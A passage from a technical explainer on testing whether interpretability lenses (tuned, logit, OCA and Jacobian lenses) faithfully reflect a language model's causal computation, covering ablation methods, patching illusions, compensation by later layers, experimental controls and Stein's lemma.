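The inner product is 0.6 × 0.634 × 0.468 + 0.3 × 0.951 × 0.702 + 0.1 × 0.951 × 0.702, or 0.445. The stimulus has length 0.776 and the response has length 0.573. The product of these lengths is also 0.445, so the similarity is exactly 1, even though the model moves only about three quarters as far as the lens. Each entry in the model's last row is 0.74 times the matching entry for the lens, and dividing by the lengths removes that factor.

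With the same stimulus, other responses from the model would give different results:

| Model's new probabilities for "cat", "dog", "horse" | Length of the response | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 45%, 15% | 0.57 | 1 |
| 59.8%, 30.15%, 10.05% | 0.006 | 1 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.69 | −1 |
| 38.7%, 9.7%, 51.6% | 1.10 | 0 |

In the third row, the edit lowers the probability of "cat" in the lens's output but raises it in the model's. In the last row, "cat" loses about as much probability as in the first, but "horse" gains all of it and "dog" drops as well. The similarity is zero because it compares the whole distribution, even though the change in "cat" alone would suggest good agreement.

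In the second row, the similarity score is perfect even though the model barely responds, so a high similarity isn't enough to establish causal fidelity. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), a study of what makes a structure inside a model useful for changing its behavior, similarly treats alignment as one of three separate factors. A low value of any one can substantially reduce the causal effect.

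### Resampling ten directions in Pythia 160M

Belrose and colleagues measured the alignment at every layer of Pythia 160M, a smaller relative of the model in their ablation test. At each layer, they first used causal basis extraction to find the ten directions with the most influence on the lens. They call the space these directions span the lens's *principal subspace*. The model's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so the experiment leaves the other 758 alone.

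Instead of setting the ten components to their averages, the researchers replaced them with values from another text, a method called *resampling ablation*:

1. Run the model on a text and take the hidden state h at one layer and one token position.
2. Pick a different text at random and take a hidden state h′ from the same layer.
3. Replace the part of h that lies in the principal subspace with the corresponding part of h′, and keep the rest of h. This gives h̃.
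4. Apply the lens to h and to h̃, and compute the stimulus.
5. Run the remaining layers from h and from h̃, and compute the response.
6. Compute the similarity, then average over token positions.

They chose this kind of ablation because the model itself produces the new values, which should keep h̃ fairly close to an ordinary hidden state.

They edited one position at a time, unlike in the ablation test, so the model received no edits outside the lens's input. Information left at other positions may weaken the model's response, but a weaker response alone does not lower the similarity.

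Belrose and colleagues ran the procedure with both the tuned lens and the logit lens. They plot the results as one curve per lens and give no values in the text. Alignment is higher at later layers, and it is "somewhat higher at all layers" for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. They conclude that this is in line with the second requirement.

The tuned lens has an advantage over the logit lens at every layer, which would be unlikely by chance. But the result comes from one small model. It is evidence that the tuned lens tracks the model's responses better than the logit lens does, and weaker evidence about whether the tuned lens tracks them well.

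### Why alignment rises with depth

Belrose and colleagues call the rise with depth unsurprising. An edit made at one layer travels unchanged along the residual stream to the unembedding, and it also changes the updates that later layers compute. The logit lens captures only the first of these effects.

We can estimate the similarity this alone would give if we ignore the normalization step and suppose that the two effects on the log probabilities are perpendicular. When the later layers' effect is three times as long as the direct one, the logit lens has a similarity of 0.32 with the model's response. The similarity is 0.71 when the effects are equally long, and 0.96 when the later layers' effect is 0.3 times as long. The curve would climb towards 1 with depth even though the logit lens contains no information about the later layers.

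A high score near the end of the network is therefore weak evidence that a lens is faithful. The tuned lens's lead over the logit lens at the same layer is more informative, because it could come from what the translator has learned about the layers that the lens skips.

### Each lens faces a different test

That lead could also come from a difference in the tests, because Belrose and colleagues defined the principal subspace and the stimulus separately for each lens. They compared the tuned lens with the model's response to changes in the tuned lens's ten directions, and the logit lens with the model's response to changes in a different ten.

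Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tuned lens scores 0.6 on its own directions and the logit lens scores 0.5 on its own. If the logit lens would also score 0.6 on the tuned lens's directions, it predicts the model's response to those edits just as well, and the tuned lens leads only because the effects of its directions are easier to predict. If the logit lens would score only 0.4 there, the tuned lens is better at predicting the same edits. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but testing each lens on both sets of directions would.

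Picking out better directions is still useful, since directions that affect the output in a simple way may well matter in the model's computation. But to compare the lenses on the second requirement, we need to test both on the same edits.

### Agreement that any disturbance would produce

Zero similarity is also too low a baseline for chance. Replacing ten components of a hidden state with values from an unrelated text will often make the original prediction less likely in both the lens's output and the model's. The two outputs then change in partly the same way, even if different predictions become more likely in each.

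Suppose the lens and the model both start with "dog" at 80% and "cat" and "horse" at 10% each. After the edit, both give "dog" 40%, but the lens gives "cat" 50% while the model gives "horse" 50%. The similarity is still 0.47, even though the lens now gets the model's top prediction wrong.

*SteerCheck* (2026) found a generic effect of this sort in steering experiments, where researchers shift a model's hidden states along a direction to change its behavior. It tested random directions nearly perpendicular to the steering direction, scaled to change the output by the same KL divergence. These still produced 26.5% of the steering direction's measured effect.

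Belrose and colleagues compare the two lenses with each other but describe no baseline of this kind for the alignment scores. A researcher could build one from the same data by comparing, for a given hidden state, the lens's change when the replacement values come from one text with the model's change when they come from another. If this similarity is nearly as high as when both changes use the same text, most of the alignment reflects the loss of the original prediction, whereas a much lower similarity means the lens is tracking the effects of the particular replacement values.

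### Correlated copies that move together

The resampling test can also miss the mismatch that motivates causal tests. In the two-coordinate example, where the lens reads the first coordinate and the model reads the second, the direction with the most influence on the lens is (0.92, 0.38). Resampling that direction from the state (−1, −1) into the state (1, 1) changes the component along it from 1.31 to −1.31, and the hidden state becomes (−1.41, 0).

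The lens reads −1.41, and its probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 4%. The model reads 0, and its probability falls from 90% to 50%. The similarity is 1 because both moved towards "no", even though the lens reads nothing that the model uses. The direction tilts towards the model's coordinate, which moves the model a little the right way, and the similarity doesn't measure how far. A two-word vocabulary exaggerates the problem, because the only possible scores are 1 and −1. With a realistic vocabulary, there are more ways to detect a lens that reads the wrong copy.

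Resampling several directions together makes the test even more lenient. If the principal subspace contains both coordinates, resampling turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1), an ordinary hidden state on which every zero-loss lens agrees with the model. The lens that reads 2h₁ − h₂ has the wrong sign for the second coordinate but would still score 1. It scores −1 when only the second coordinate is set to zero.

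In Pythia, ten directions out of 768 will probably contain some correlated features in full and others only in part. Resampling the ten directions one at a time would be a harder test, because it would break correlations among them that resampling them together preserves.

### Opposed responses within an average

The published curves average the similarity over token positions, so a mean of 0.6 could come from a similarity of 0.6 at every position, or from perfect agreement at 80% of positions and exact opposition at the other 20%. In the second case, someone who used the lens to choose edits would push the model the wrong way one time in five.

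The average also gives a position where the edit barely changes the model's output as much weight as one where it changes the model's top prediction. Weighting each similarity by the size of the change in output would correct this. Reporting the share of negative similarities would show how often the lens predicts the wrong direction.

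## How the choice of intervention changes the verdict

In the tests described so far, Belrose and colleagues measured influence by setting a component to its average, and alignment by copying components from another text. The choice of edit affects the result, even though the model depends on the component equally in either case. In the two-coordinate example, replacing the coordinate that the model reads with its average changes the model's output by 0.53 bits. Replacing it with the value from a randomly chosen text leaves it the same half the time and changes its sign the other half, and the output changes by 1.27 bits on average.

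### What goes in place of the erased component

An ablation can't leave a gap in a hidden state, so it has to put some value where the old one was.

| Ablation | Replacement | How the edited state can become abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Zero may lie far from every value the component normally takes |
| Mean | The component's average over a dataset | The average may fall between two groups of normal values |
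| Resampling | The component's value on another text, chosen at random | The value is normal but may contradict the rest of the hidden state |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the output least on average | Nothing requires this constant to be a normal value |

Mean ablation avoids the worst problem of zero ablation, but it can fail badly when the later layers respond to a threshold. Suppose a component's value is 4 on a quarter of all texts and 12 on the rest, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% when the value is above 11 and 10% otherwise. The average is 10, which never occurs in practice and is below the threshold, so under mean ablation the model gives "yes" a probability of 10% on every text.

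| Ablation | Value inserted | Influence on the model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.90 |
| Mean | 10 | 1.90 |
| Resampling | 4 or 12 | 0.95 |
| Optimal | 12 | 0.63 |

Zero and mean ablation both make the model favor "no" on every text, which reverses its answer on three quarters of them. Ablation with the optimal constant reverses it on only one quarter. Mean ablation therefore looks three times as damaging as optimal-constant ablation, although both remove the same information.

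### Optimal ablation

Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed the last of these methods in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). They distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model. *Deletion* removes information that the later layers need. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so the model treats the text as a different text or receives a combination of signals that was absent from its training.

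Their example is a classifier that sees only two inputs and always identifies them with complete confidence. If it lost the information that separates them, it could sensibly give each label 50%, which is a KL divergence of 1 bit from its original output. If an experimenter instead inserts the component from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label, and the KL divergence is infinite. This second divergence measures how effectively the inserted component produces the wrong label.

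To keep spoofing small, Li and Janson look for the constant that minimizes the average KL divergence between the model's original output and its output after the edit. They usually start from the component's average and improve it by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the current text can produce a lower average divergence. Resampling, for example, uses many constants, and their average divergence can't be lower than that of the best one. Any divergence beyond that minimum must therefore come from spoofing. Some of the minimum may also come from spoofing, because every available value may give the later layers false information.

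The difference is large in practice. The researchers ablated the parts of GPT-2 small one at a time on a task called *indirect object identification*. A typical prompt is "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", and the model should continue with "Anna". For the median part, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. Their argument implies that about two thirds of the apparent importance under mean ablation came from giving the later layers misleading information.

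They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same prompt with different names. This keeps most of the context consistent, but it needs a task with a fixed template, which ordinary text doesn't provide. Optimal ablation's ranking of the model's parts was closest to that of counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation was about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

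A constant chosen to preserve behavior might also create behavior that the remaining parts don't produce by themselves. To check this, the researchers kept random sets of 400 to 500 connections in the model and optimally ablated all the others. The average loss was 2.7, compared with 0.18 for a set of connections they had selected for the task, so well-chosen constants evidently could not make up for missing computation.

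Optimal ablation is difficult to use in lens tests because the best constant for the lens will generally differ from the best one for the model, and using separate constants would mean comparing responses to different edits. Mean ablation applies the same edit to both, but it may suit the lens better than the model. Li and Janson show that the average is the best constant when the later computation is linear and the loss is a squared distance. A tuned lens is close to linear, but the model's remaining layers are not. Mean ablation could therefore add spoofing damage to the model's influence and little to the lens's. This would move points up from the lower right corner of the plot and make the lens look more faithful than it is.

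### The OCA lens

Li and Janson also used optimal ablation to build a lens. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a small network called an MLP then transforms each position separately. Their *optimal constant attention lens*, or OCA lens, keeps the later MLPs and disables the later attention:

1. Take the hidden state at the last token position after layer i.
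2. Run the remaining layers from that state, but replace each attention output at that position with a constant vector.
3. Apply the model's own final normalization and unembedding.
4. Train the constants so that the result matches the model's final distribution.

Since no information can arrive from other positions after layer i, the lens's loss shows how much of the prediction the hidden state already supports. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers and 1,600-coordinate hidden states, so an OCA lens has at most 76,800 learned parameters, compared with about 2.6 million for a tuned lens at a single layer.

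Despite this, the OCA lens predicts GPT-2-XL's output better than the tuned lens does. Its loss falls below 0.01 at about layer 35, while the tuned lens's loss stays above that even at the last layer. An identity translator would have no loss at the last layer, so some of the gap there may come from training rather than from what a linear map can express. The OCA lens can also apply the model's own nonlinear MLPs, which a tuned lens has to approximate with a single matrix.

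To compare causal fidelity, the researchers used two metrics that correspond to the requirements of Belrose and colleagues:

- *Magnitude correlation* is the correlation, across interventions, between the average size of the lens's response and that of the model's.
- *Direction similarity* is the average stimulus-response alignment.

They found that causal basis extraction took a lot of compute and was unstable, so they approximated the basis from the lens's matrix. They scaled the matrix by the covariance of the hidden states, so that a direction counts for more the more the states vary along it, and then used singular value decomposition to find the directions with the largest effect. The OCA lens has no single matrix, so they fitted a linear map to it and used that map's weights.

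The OCA lens scored significantly better on both metrics at every layer when they mean-ablated one basis direction at a time. They repeated the comparison with four other interventions:

- mean ablation of random directions, drawn from the hidden states' own covariance
- random shifts along basis directions
- random shifts along directions drawn from the covariance, scaled to change the model's output by an average loss of about 0.2
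- resampling of the 100 leading basis directions together

The advantage held in every case, so it probably doesn't depend on one kind of edit. The alignment experiment on Pythia 160M had a weakness, which was that it tested each lens on edits along that lens's own directions. The random directions remove this weakness because both lenses are tested on edits from the same distribution. But the comparison doesn't include zero ablation or optimal ablation, the method the lens is named after.

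Some of this advantage comes from the OCA lens containing all the model's later MLPs, which makes it respond to many edits as the model does. That is a legitimate way to make a lens faithful, but each reading takes more computation, and the good scores are weak evidence of how faithful a purely linear lens can be.

### Hidden states that the model never produces

All these edits can produce hidden states that no text would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined how often this happens and when it matters. They tested three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and exchanging a learned part of the state. In all three, edited states were farther from natural states than natural states were from each other.

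An intervention can produce an unnatural state even when the replacement comes from a real text. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging coordinates between points in a shape will eventually produce a point outside it, unless the shape is a box aligned with those coordinates. Only in such a box can each coordinate vary independently of the others.

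An unnatural state can be harmless. An edit may move the state along directions that don't affect any later layer, so the output stays the same. Or a component may matter only through its sign, so changing it from 3 to 1 has no effect, even if 1 never normally occurs with the rest of that state. An unnatural state becomes harmful when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a unit or direction that stays inactive on natural states.

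Grant and colleagues give an example with a hidden state of four coordinates and three units that read it. A unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network answers "class A" if any unit is active. Only the first two units are ever active on natural class A states, and none is active on natural class B states. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now answers "class A", as expected, but only because of the third unit, which no natural state activates, while the first two stay inactive. The experiment appears to confirm how the network recognizes class A, even though the network produced this answer through a different mechanism.

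Such an edit can also cause a change in behavior that appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the edited state gives "class A" in most contexts but switches to a third class when a context value passes 0.75. No natural state gives that class while the context value is below 1. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the problem.

One way to keep edited states close to natural ones, when the intervention is trained, is to add a penalty for the distance between the edited state and the average of natural states that have the values the edit is meant to produce. In an experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, training with a version of the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes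 they had not been trained on. The penalty doesn't distinguish harmful divergence from harmless divergence, and the researchers who proposed it say they have no reliable way to tell them apart.

This remedy doesn't carry over directly to a lens test. A lens direction has no labeled value, so there is no obvious set of natural states to aim for. More importantly, a lens test sometimes needs unnatural states. In the two-coordinate example, only a state such as (0, 1) distinguishes the lens from the model, so we couldn't detect the mismatch if we required edited states to be natural.

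Smaller edits are a reasonable compromise because they keep the state much closer to natural ones and can still show a difference between the lens and the model. Moving the first coordinate from 1 to 0.9 lowers the lens's probability of "yes" from 90% to 88% and leaves the model's at 90%. But a small edit measures only local sensitivity and can miss a threshold further away, so an experimenter can increase the edit in steps. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting the divergence and repeating the test in different contexts.

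### An edit that switches on an idle pathway

Hidden pathways cause particular trouble when an experimenter patches a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the output as if it had altered a feature, even if the model doesn't use that direction to carry the feature. Their recipe combines two directions:

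- A *disconnected* direction varies with the feature but has no effect on the output.
- A *dormant* direction could affect the output, but it doesn't vary with the feature on natural inputs.

In a toy network, an input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the network returns x. The third coordinate carries the signal. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it can affect the output but is always 0. Patching along the first or second direction alone doesn't change the output. Patching along their sum does, because it transfers the variation in the disconnected direction to the dormant one.

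An input of 1 has hidden state (1, 0, 1). If we replace its component along (0.71, 0.71, 0) with the one from an input of 5, the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third coordinate, which this edit leaves unchanged, would give the same output.

Changing the type of ablation doesn't help. If the inputs average zero, mean-ablating the same direction turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Erasing the third coordinate also gives 0. Mean ablation and resampling would therefore both make the direction look essential, which would be misleading.

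Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task with two names. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to look for the information about which name comes first. DAS trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's output in a chosen way. They scored each patch by the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that it removed. At 100%, the model prefers neither name.

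| What they patched | In the MLP of layer 8 | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS learned | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP state slightly helped the model choose the correct name, but patching one direction within it reduced the model's preference for that name by nearly half. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which cannot affect the MLP's output, eliminated most of that effect. An MLP in this model has 3,072 internal values but an output of only 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal state must be disconnected. The residual stream has no built-in bottleneck of this kind, and the effect of patching a direction there mostly survived the same removal. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less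 prone to this problem, which is somewhat reassuring for lenses.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard the effects as facts about representations spread over many units. They argue that a feature the model uses will often overlap with disconnected directions, because natural states vary in those directions too.

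The toy network supports this. Its third coordinate plainly carries the signal but also has a disconnected part. Removing that part and patching what remains brings the output for inputs 1 and 5 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the third coordinate, the only direction that everyone accepts.

The result depends on whether we rescale the vector left after the removal. Wu and colleagues keep its length of 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a unit vector. If we stretch the remaining vector to length 1, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third coordinate passes. Wu and colleagues write that normalizing would make the loss larger, but the direct calculation gives no loss. However, the supposedly illusory direction leaves the same unit vector behind, so it passes too, and the test can't separate the two directions in this network. Makelov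 and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden coordinates would exchange the directions' roles.

Wu and colleagues' other objection is that the effect in GPT-2 is small. Patching the MLP direction made the model predict the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so a direction that consistently shifts half the preference is significant even if it rarely changes the top word. That seems fair if the claim is only that the direction influences the output. But the direction still isn't good evidence that this MLP normally carries the information, because patching the whole MLP had no such effect.

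### When one direction outdoes the whole state

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more recent explanation that doesn't require a dormant pathway. It proves that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. If one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of −2. A training objective that rewards larger effects will favor parts with larger effects than the whole, whether or not they isolate a concept more cleanly.

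On a movie-review task, a direction that DAS found just before the output of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of replacing the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to aim for the effect of the full input instead of the largest possible effect, and most such excess disappeared across fourteen models. They recommend the whole-state patch as a reference because it involves no training.

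The search for a lens's most important directions also favors directions whose erasure has a large effect. In the two-coordinate example, erasing the entire hidden state changes the lens's output by 0.53 bits, but erasing only the top direction changes it by 0.83 bits. In units of log 9, erasing the top direction lowers the log odds of "yes" by 1.21 and erasing the remaining direction raises them by 0.21, so erasing the whole state lowers them by 1.00.

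Unlike DAS, causal basis extraction selects directions for their effect on the lens, without using the model's responses to edits. It can exaggerate the lens's dependence on a direction, but it has no tendency to favor directions that activate dormant pathways in the model. Training the directions on the model's responses would remove this protection.

### Later layers that compensate

An idle pathway can make an unused direction look important. An intervention can also miss a direction the model does use, because other parts of the model compensate for its loss. In BERT, for example, later layers rebuilt much of the part-of-speech information that Elazar and colleagues had deleted. Makelov and colleagues mention that a model may represent the same feature in another place, or may have normally inactive backup components that respond when the usual signal disappears. They cite a 2023 study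 in which McGrath and colleagues found such backup behavior in large language models after ablating whole components.

Even partial compensation can hide almost all of a direction's influence. If erasing a direction lowers the logit of the correct word by 0.5 and a later component then raises it by 0.4, a fifth of the original effect remains. Measured influence grows with the square of the effect when the effect is small, so it falls to about 4% of what it would have been without compensation.

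When the model's later layers compensate for the erasure, a tuned lens's output still shows the full effect because the lens skips those layers. The direction then appears in the lower right corner of the plot, as if only the lens used it. The OCA lens can reproduce compensation by later MLPs, but not by later attention, which it replaces with constants.

Researchers can look for compensation by running the model twice with the erasure. In the first run, the later layers respond normally. In the second, researchers hold each later layer's update at its value from a run without the erasure. If the output changes much more in the second run, the later layers were counteracting the edit. This test works best for directions that the unembedding reads directly. A direction that matters only through the later layers would show no effect while their updates are fixed, so researchers would have to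 release the layers one at a time to find where it acts.

### Controls for a sound test

An experiment on attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, shows how much a few basic controls can change a conclusion. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small on a copying task. The model sees four words, then the first three again, and should supply the fourth.

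The first problem was a bug in an existing program, which was meant to remove one head by setting a slice of the attention layer's output to zero. The layer has already mixed the heads by that point, so the program removed a bit of every head. When Huang set the correct slice to zero before the mixing, the effects barely correlated with the earlier ones (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Lens experiments can contain similar mistakes, such as editing the state before a normalization step that the lens applies. Researchers can easily check that an edit changes the intended component, leaves everything perpendicular to it alone, and has no effect once removed.

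Huang then chose the five most important heads on half the examples and measured their effect on the other half, because the top of any ranking includes some directions or heads that scored high by chance. On the held-out half, ablating these heads lowered the log probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Huang also tested 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029 nats, and 1,000 random sets from the same layers as the chosen five, whose average effect was 0.051 nats. None of these sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

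The effect was therefore real, but the controls did not support a stronger claim. Huang also tested whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The difference was 0.139 nats, and 7.8% of random sets of heads would equal or exceed it. With a larger sample, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and the share of random sets rose to 27.4%. Removing these five heads may just disturb the model in general. The equivalent test on the smaller DistilGPT2 did find a specific effect.

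A variance-matched baseline, which the Pythia ablation test lacked, is the equivalent for a lens of choosing heads from the same layers. The random directions that Li and Janson used come close to this baseline. For a closer match, a researcher could draw many random directions for each lens direction and keep those whose variance is within, say, 10% of that lens direction's variance. The lens's directions should come from one set of texts and the measurements from another, as in Belrose and colleagues' ablation test.

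Huang used only zero ablation and lists this as a limitation, because a head's output is never exactly zero in normal use. A lens test should use at least mean ablation and resampling, and preferably edits of several sizes. If mean ablation and resampling give very different rankings of how much the lens's leading directions influence the model, the rankings depend on the inserted values, and neither is a reliable guide to what the model uses.

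## Why the direction that predicts best may not be the one the model uses

The tests so far can detect a mismatch between a trained lens and the model. Training can produce this mismatch because a lens learns how the model's output varies with the hidden state across ordinary texts, while an intervention measures how the output responds when an experimenter changes only the hidden state. These two quantities are equal only under conditions that language models probably don't meet.

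### The best linear predictor

Suppose a linear lens predicts a single number y, such as the logit of one token, from a hidden state h. To keep the formulas short, we measure both from their averages. The lens's prediction is w · h, and training looks for the weights w that minimize the average of (y − w · h)². At the minimum, the lens's errors have no correlation with any coordinate of h, since otherwise a small change to the weights would reduce them. This condition gives

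w = Cov(h)⁻¹ Cov(h, y)

Cov(h, y) lists the covariance of each coordinate with the output, and Cov(h) is the matrix of covariances among the coordinates. Multiplying by the inverse of Cov(h) corrects for correlations among coordinates. If two coordinates are always equal, as in the earlier example, Cov(h) has no inverse and infinitely many lenses predict equally well.

The correction can put a large weight on a coordinate that is uncorrelated with the output. Suppose the first coordinate is a signal plus noise, the second is the same noise alone, and the output is the signal. The best weights are (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise. But when the signal rises by 1 in ordinary text, the hidden state moves by (1, 0). Moving it along (1, −1) would also change the noise. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) makes the same distinction for two-class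 probes, whose weights are not the same thing as the direction in which the classes differ. The best direction for reading a concept therefore need not be the best one for editing it.

### The average gradient

Predicting the effect of a small edit requires the gradient of the output, which gives the change in y per unit change in each coordinate. In a nonlinear model the gradient varies from one hidden state to the next, so a lens with fixed weights can match only its average. The Jacobian lens consists of such averages. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that the averaged vector is the direction in which a very small push raises the output most, on average across contexts.

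A model can use a coordinate even if the average gradient along it is zero. Suppose the output is a × c, where a is the coordinate and c is +1 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half. Raising a by 1 raises the output by 1 in the first half and lowers it by 1 in the second, so the average change is zero.

### Stein's lemma

The best predictor and the average gradient look unrelated, since one comes from covariances and the other from derivatives. The statistician Charles Stein found a condition under which they are equal. With one coordinate h, an output f(h) and a probability density p(h), integration by parts gives

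average of f′(h) = ∫ f′(h) p(h) dh = −∫ f(h) p′(h) dh

provided f(h) p(h) vanishes for very large and very small h. For a Gaussian density with mean μ and variance σ², p′(h) equals −p(h)(h − μ)/σ². Substituting this gives

average of f′(h) = average of f(h)(h − μ)/σ² = Cov(h, f(h)) / Var(h)

The right-hand side is the weight of the best linear predictor. The same argument works in many dimensions, where the average gradient equals Cov(h)⁻¹ Cov(h, f(h)). Stein's lemma requires that the hidden states be Gaussian and that the output depend only on the hidden state.

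The first condition matters only if the model is nonlinear. If the output is a linear function of the hidden state, the best predictor recovers that function under any distribution whose covariance matrix has an inverse. For a nonlinear output such as h³, the shape of the distribution matters a great deal, even if the mean is always 0 and the variance always 1:

| Distribution of h | Average gradient of h³ | Best linear weight |
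|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 3 |
| Uniform (no tails) | 3 | 1.8 |
| Laplace (heavy tails) | 3 | 6 |

Heavy tails raise the best weight because large values of h have large outputs, and squared error penalizes a lens severely for missing them.

The average gradient and the best linear weight can even have opposite signs. Suppose the hidden state h falls into two tight clusters, around −1 and +1. Within each cluster the output rises by 1 for each unit of h, but it averages +1 in the left cluster and −1 in the right. The average gradient is then 1, while the best linear weight is about −1. A lens with that weight predicts the wrong sign of change for a small edit within a cluster, but the right sign for an edit that moves the state from one cluster to the other. Neither number describes every edit, so the average gradient is a fair standard only for small edits.

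### Information from another token position

The second condition fails whenever later layers bring in information through attention. Suppose the hidden state under study contains a number a, an earlier token position contains b, and a later layer copies b to the output. The model never uses a. Both numbers have variance 1, and their correlation across texts is 0.8.

The lens's input contains a but not b. The covariance between a and the output is 0.8 and the variance of a is 1, so the lens learns a weight of 0.8. The gradient of the output with respect to a is zero. Raising a by 1 therefore raises the lens's prediction by 0.8 but doesn't change the model's output.

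The lens's estimate of 0.8 is statistically correct. When a is higher by 1 in ordinary text, the output is higher by 0.8 on average, and the lens explains 64% of the output's variance. With the causally correct weight of zero, it would explain none. Training therefore favors the unfaithful lens, and more data would only make the estimate more precise.

This happens even if a and b are jointly Gaussian. Stein's lemma still holds, but it applies to the expected output given a, which is 0.8a. The slope, 0.8, describes how the expected output changes with the observed value of a. It doesn't give the effect of editing a, because an edit breaks the link with b that the expectation relies on.

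If the model also used a directly, the lens's weight on a would be the sum of the two effects. With an output of b − 0.5a, that weight would be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, while the true effect of a is −0.5. The bias comes from omitting b, so if b were also in the lens's input, least squares would find the correct weights for both numbers.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examines probes that predict how likely a model is to give an answer. It splits the gap between a probe's weight and the average gradient into two error terms and estimates each, one for non-Gaussian states and one for omitted variables. For the directions that a feature-discovery score selected, the average gradient was only a few percent of the probe's weight, and each error term was about as large as the weight. The gradient and the weight had opposite signs for 22 to 36% of the pairs of directions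 and tasks, but this is not evidence of a mismatch, because sampling noise alone would have produced more disagreement.

### The dispute over Gaussian hidden states

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use Stein's lemma to explain why the Jacobian lens works. They treat it as an approximation to the best linear predictor of the model's final hidden states, averaged over the present and later token positions. They show that when states aren't Gaussian, the gap between the lens and this predictor exactly equals the covariance between the output and the density's departure from Gaussian form. They report that on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, this gap and the error from nonlinearity both shrink as the lens's layer gets closer to the output. In their view, this explains why the lens fails in early layers.

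Their total adds the squared size of the gap in weights to the squared error that remains under the best weights. The exact calculation would first scale the gap by the variance of the hidden states, because an error along a direction in which the states hardly vary has little effect on the prediction. Their sum is right only if the states vary equally and independently in every direction, which is far from true in models where a few coordinates dominate.

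Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the explanation because transformer hidden states are "notoriously non-Gaussian". A few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and some features have heavy tails. They propose that averaging gradients favors directions with three properties:

- A small push along the direction has a large effect by the final layer.
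- The effect points the same way at successive token positions.
- The effect points the same way in different contexts.

A direction's strength in the averaged matrix is the product of these three factors. None of them is the variance of the hidden states, so the selected directions may account for almost none of that variance or almost all of it. The best linear predictor, by contrast, depends directly on the covariance matrix. Ostrow and colleagues have tested their account only on small toy transformers that track several hidden variables, where it mostly predicted the order in which the lens ranked those variables.

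The most direct evidence on the Gaussian assumption comes from *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), which compares the best linear predictor of a layer's update with the average gradient of that update. Their cosine similarity is 0.44 on real hidden states and 0.98 on synthetic states with the same mean and covariance, so the shape of the real distribution accounts for most of the gap between predictor and gradient. This favors Ostrow and colleagues, at least for the models measured.

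Hidden states may be more non-Gaussian in some models than in others. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) argues that residual connections carry any departure from Gaussian form into later layers, where it may accumulate. But *Sliding Networks* (2026) reports that residual activations stayed approximately Gaussian throughout training in a GPT-2-style model trained with Muon, a recent optimizer. In a small logic task, the more common optimizer Adam produced a visibly non-Gaussian distribution, while two alternatives didn't.

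In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use Stein's lemma to motivate an extension to words that span several tokens. The extension takes the average hidden state just before a given word, subtracts the average for other words and multiplies the difference by the inverse covariance. The researchers warn that activations are not Gaussian and that the output depends on more than the hidden state. The second problem would remain even if activations were Gaussian, because future outputs also depend on information from other positions. They also note that the result behaves in some ways like a tuned lens.

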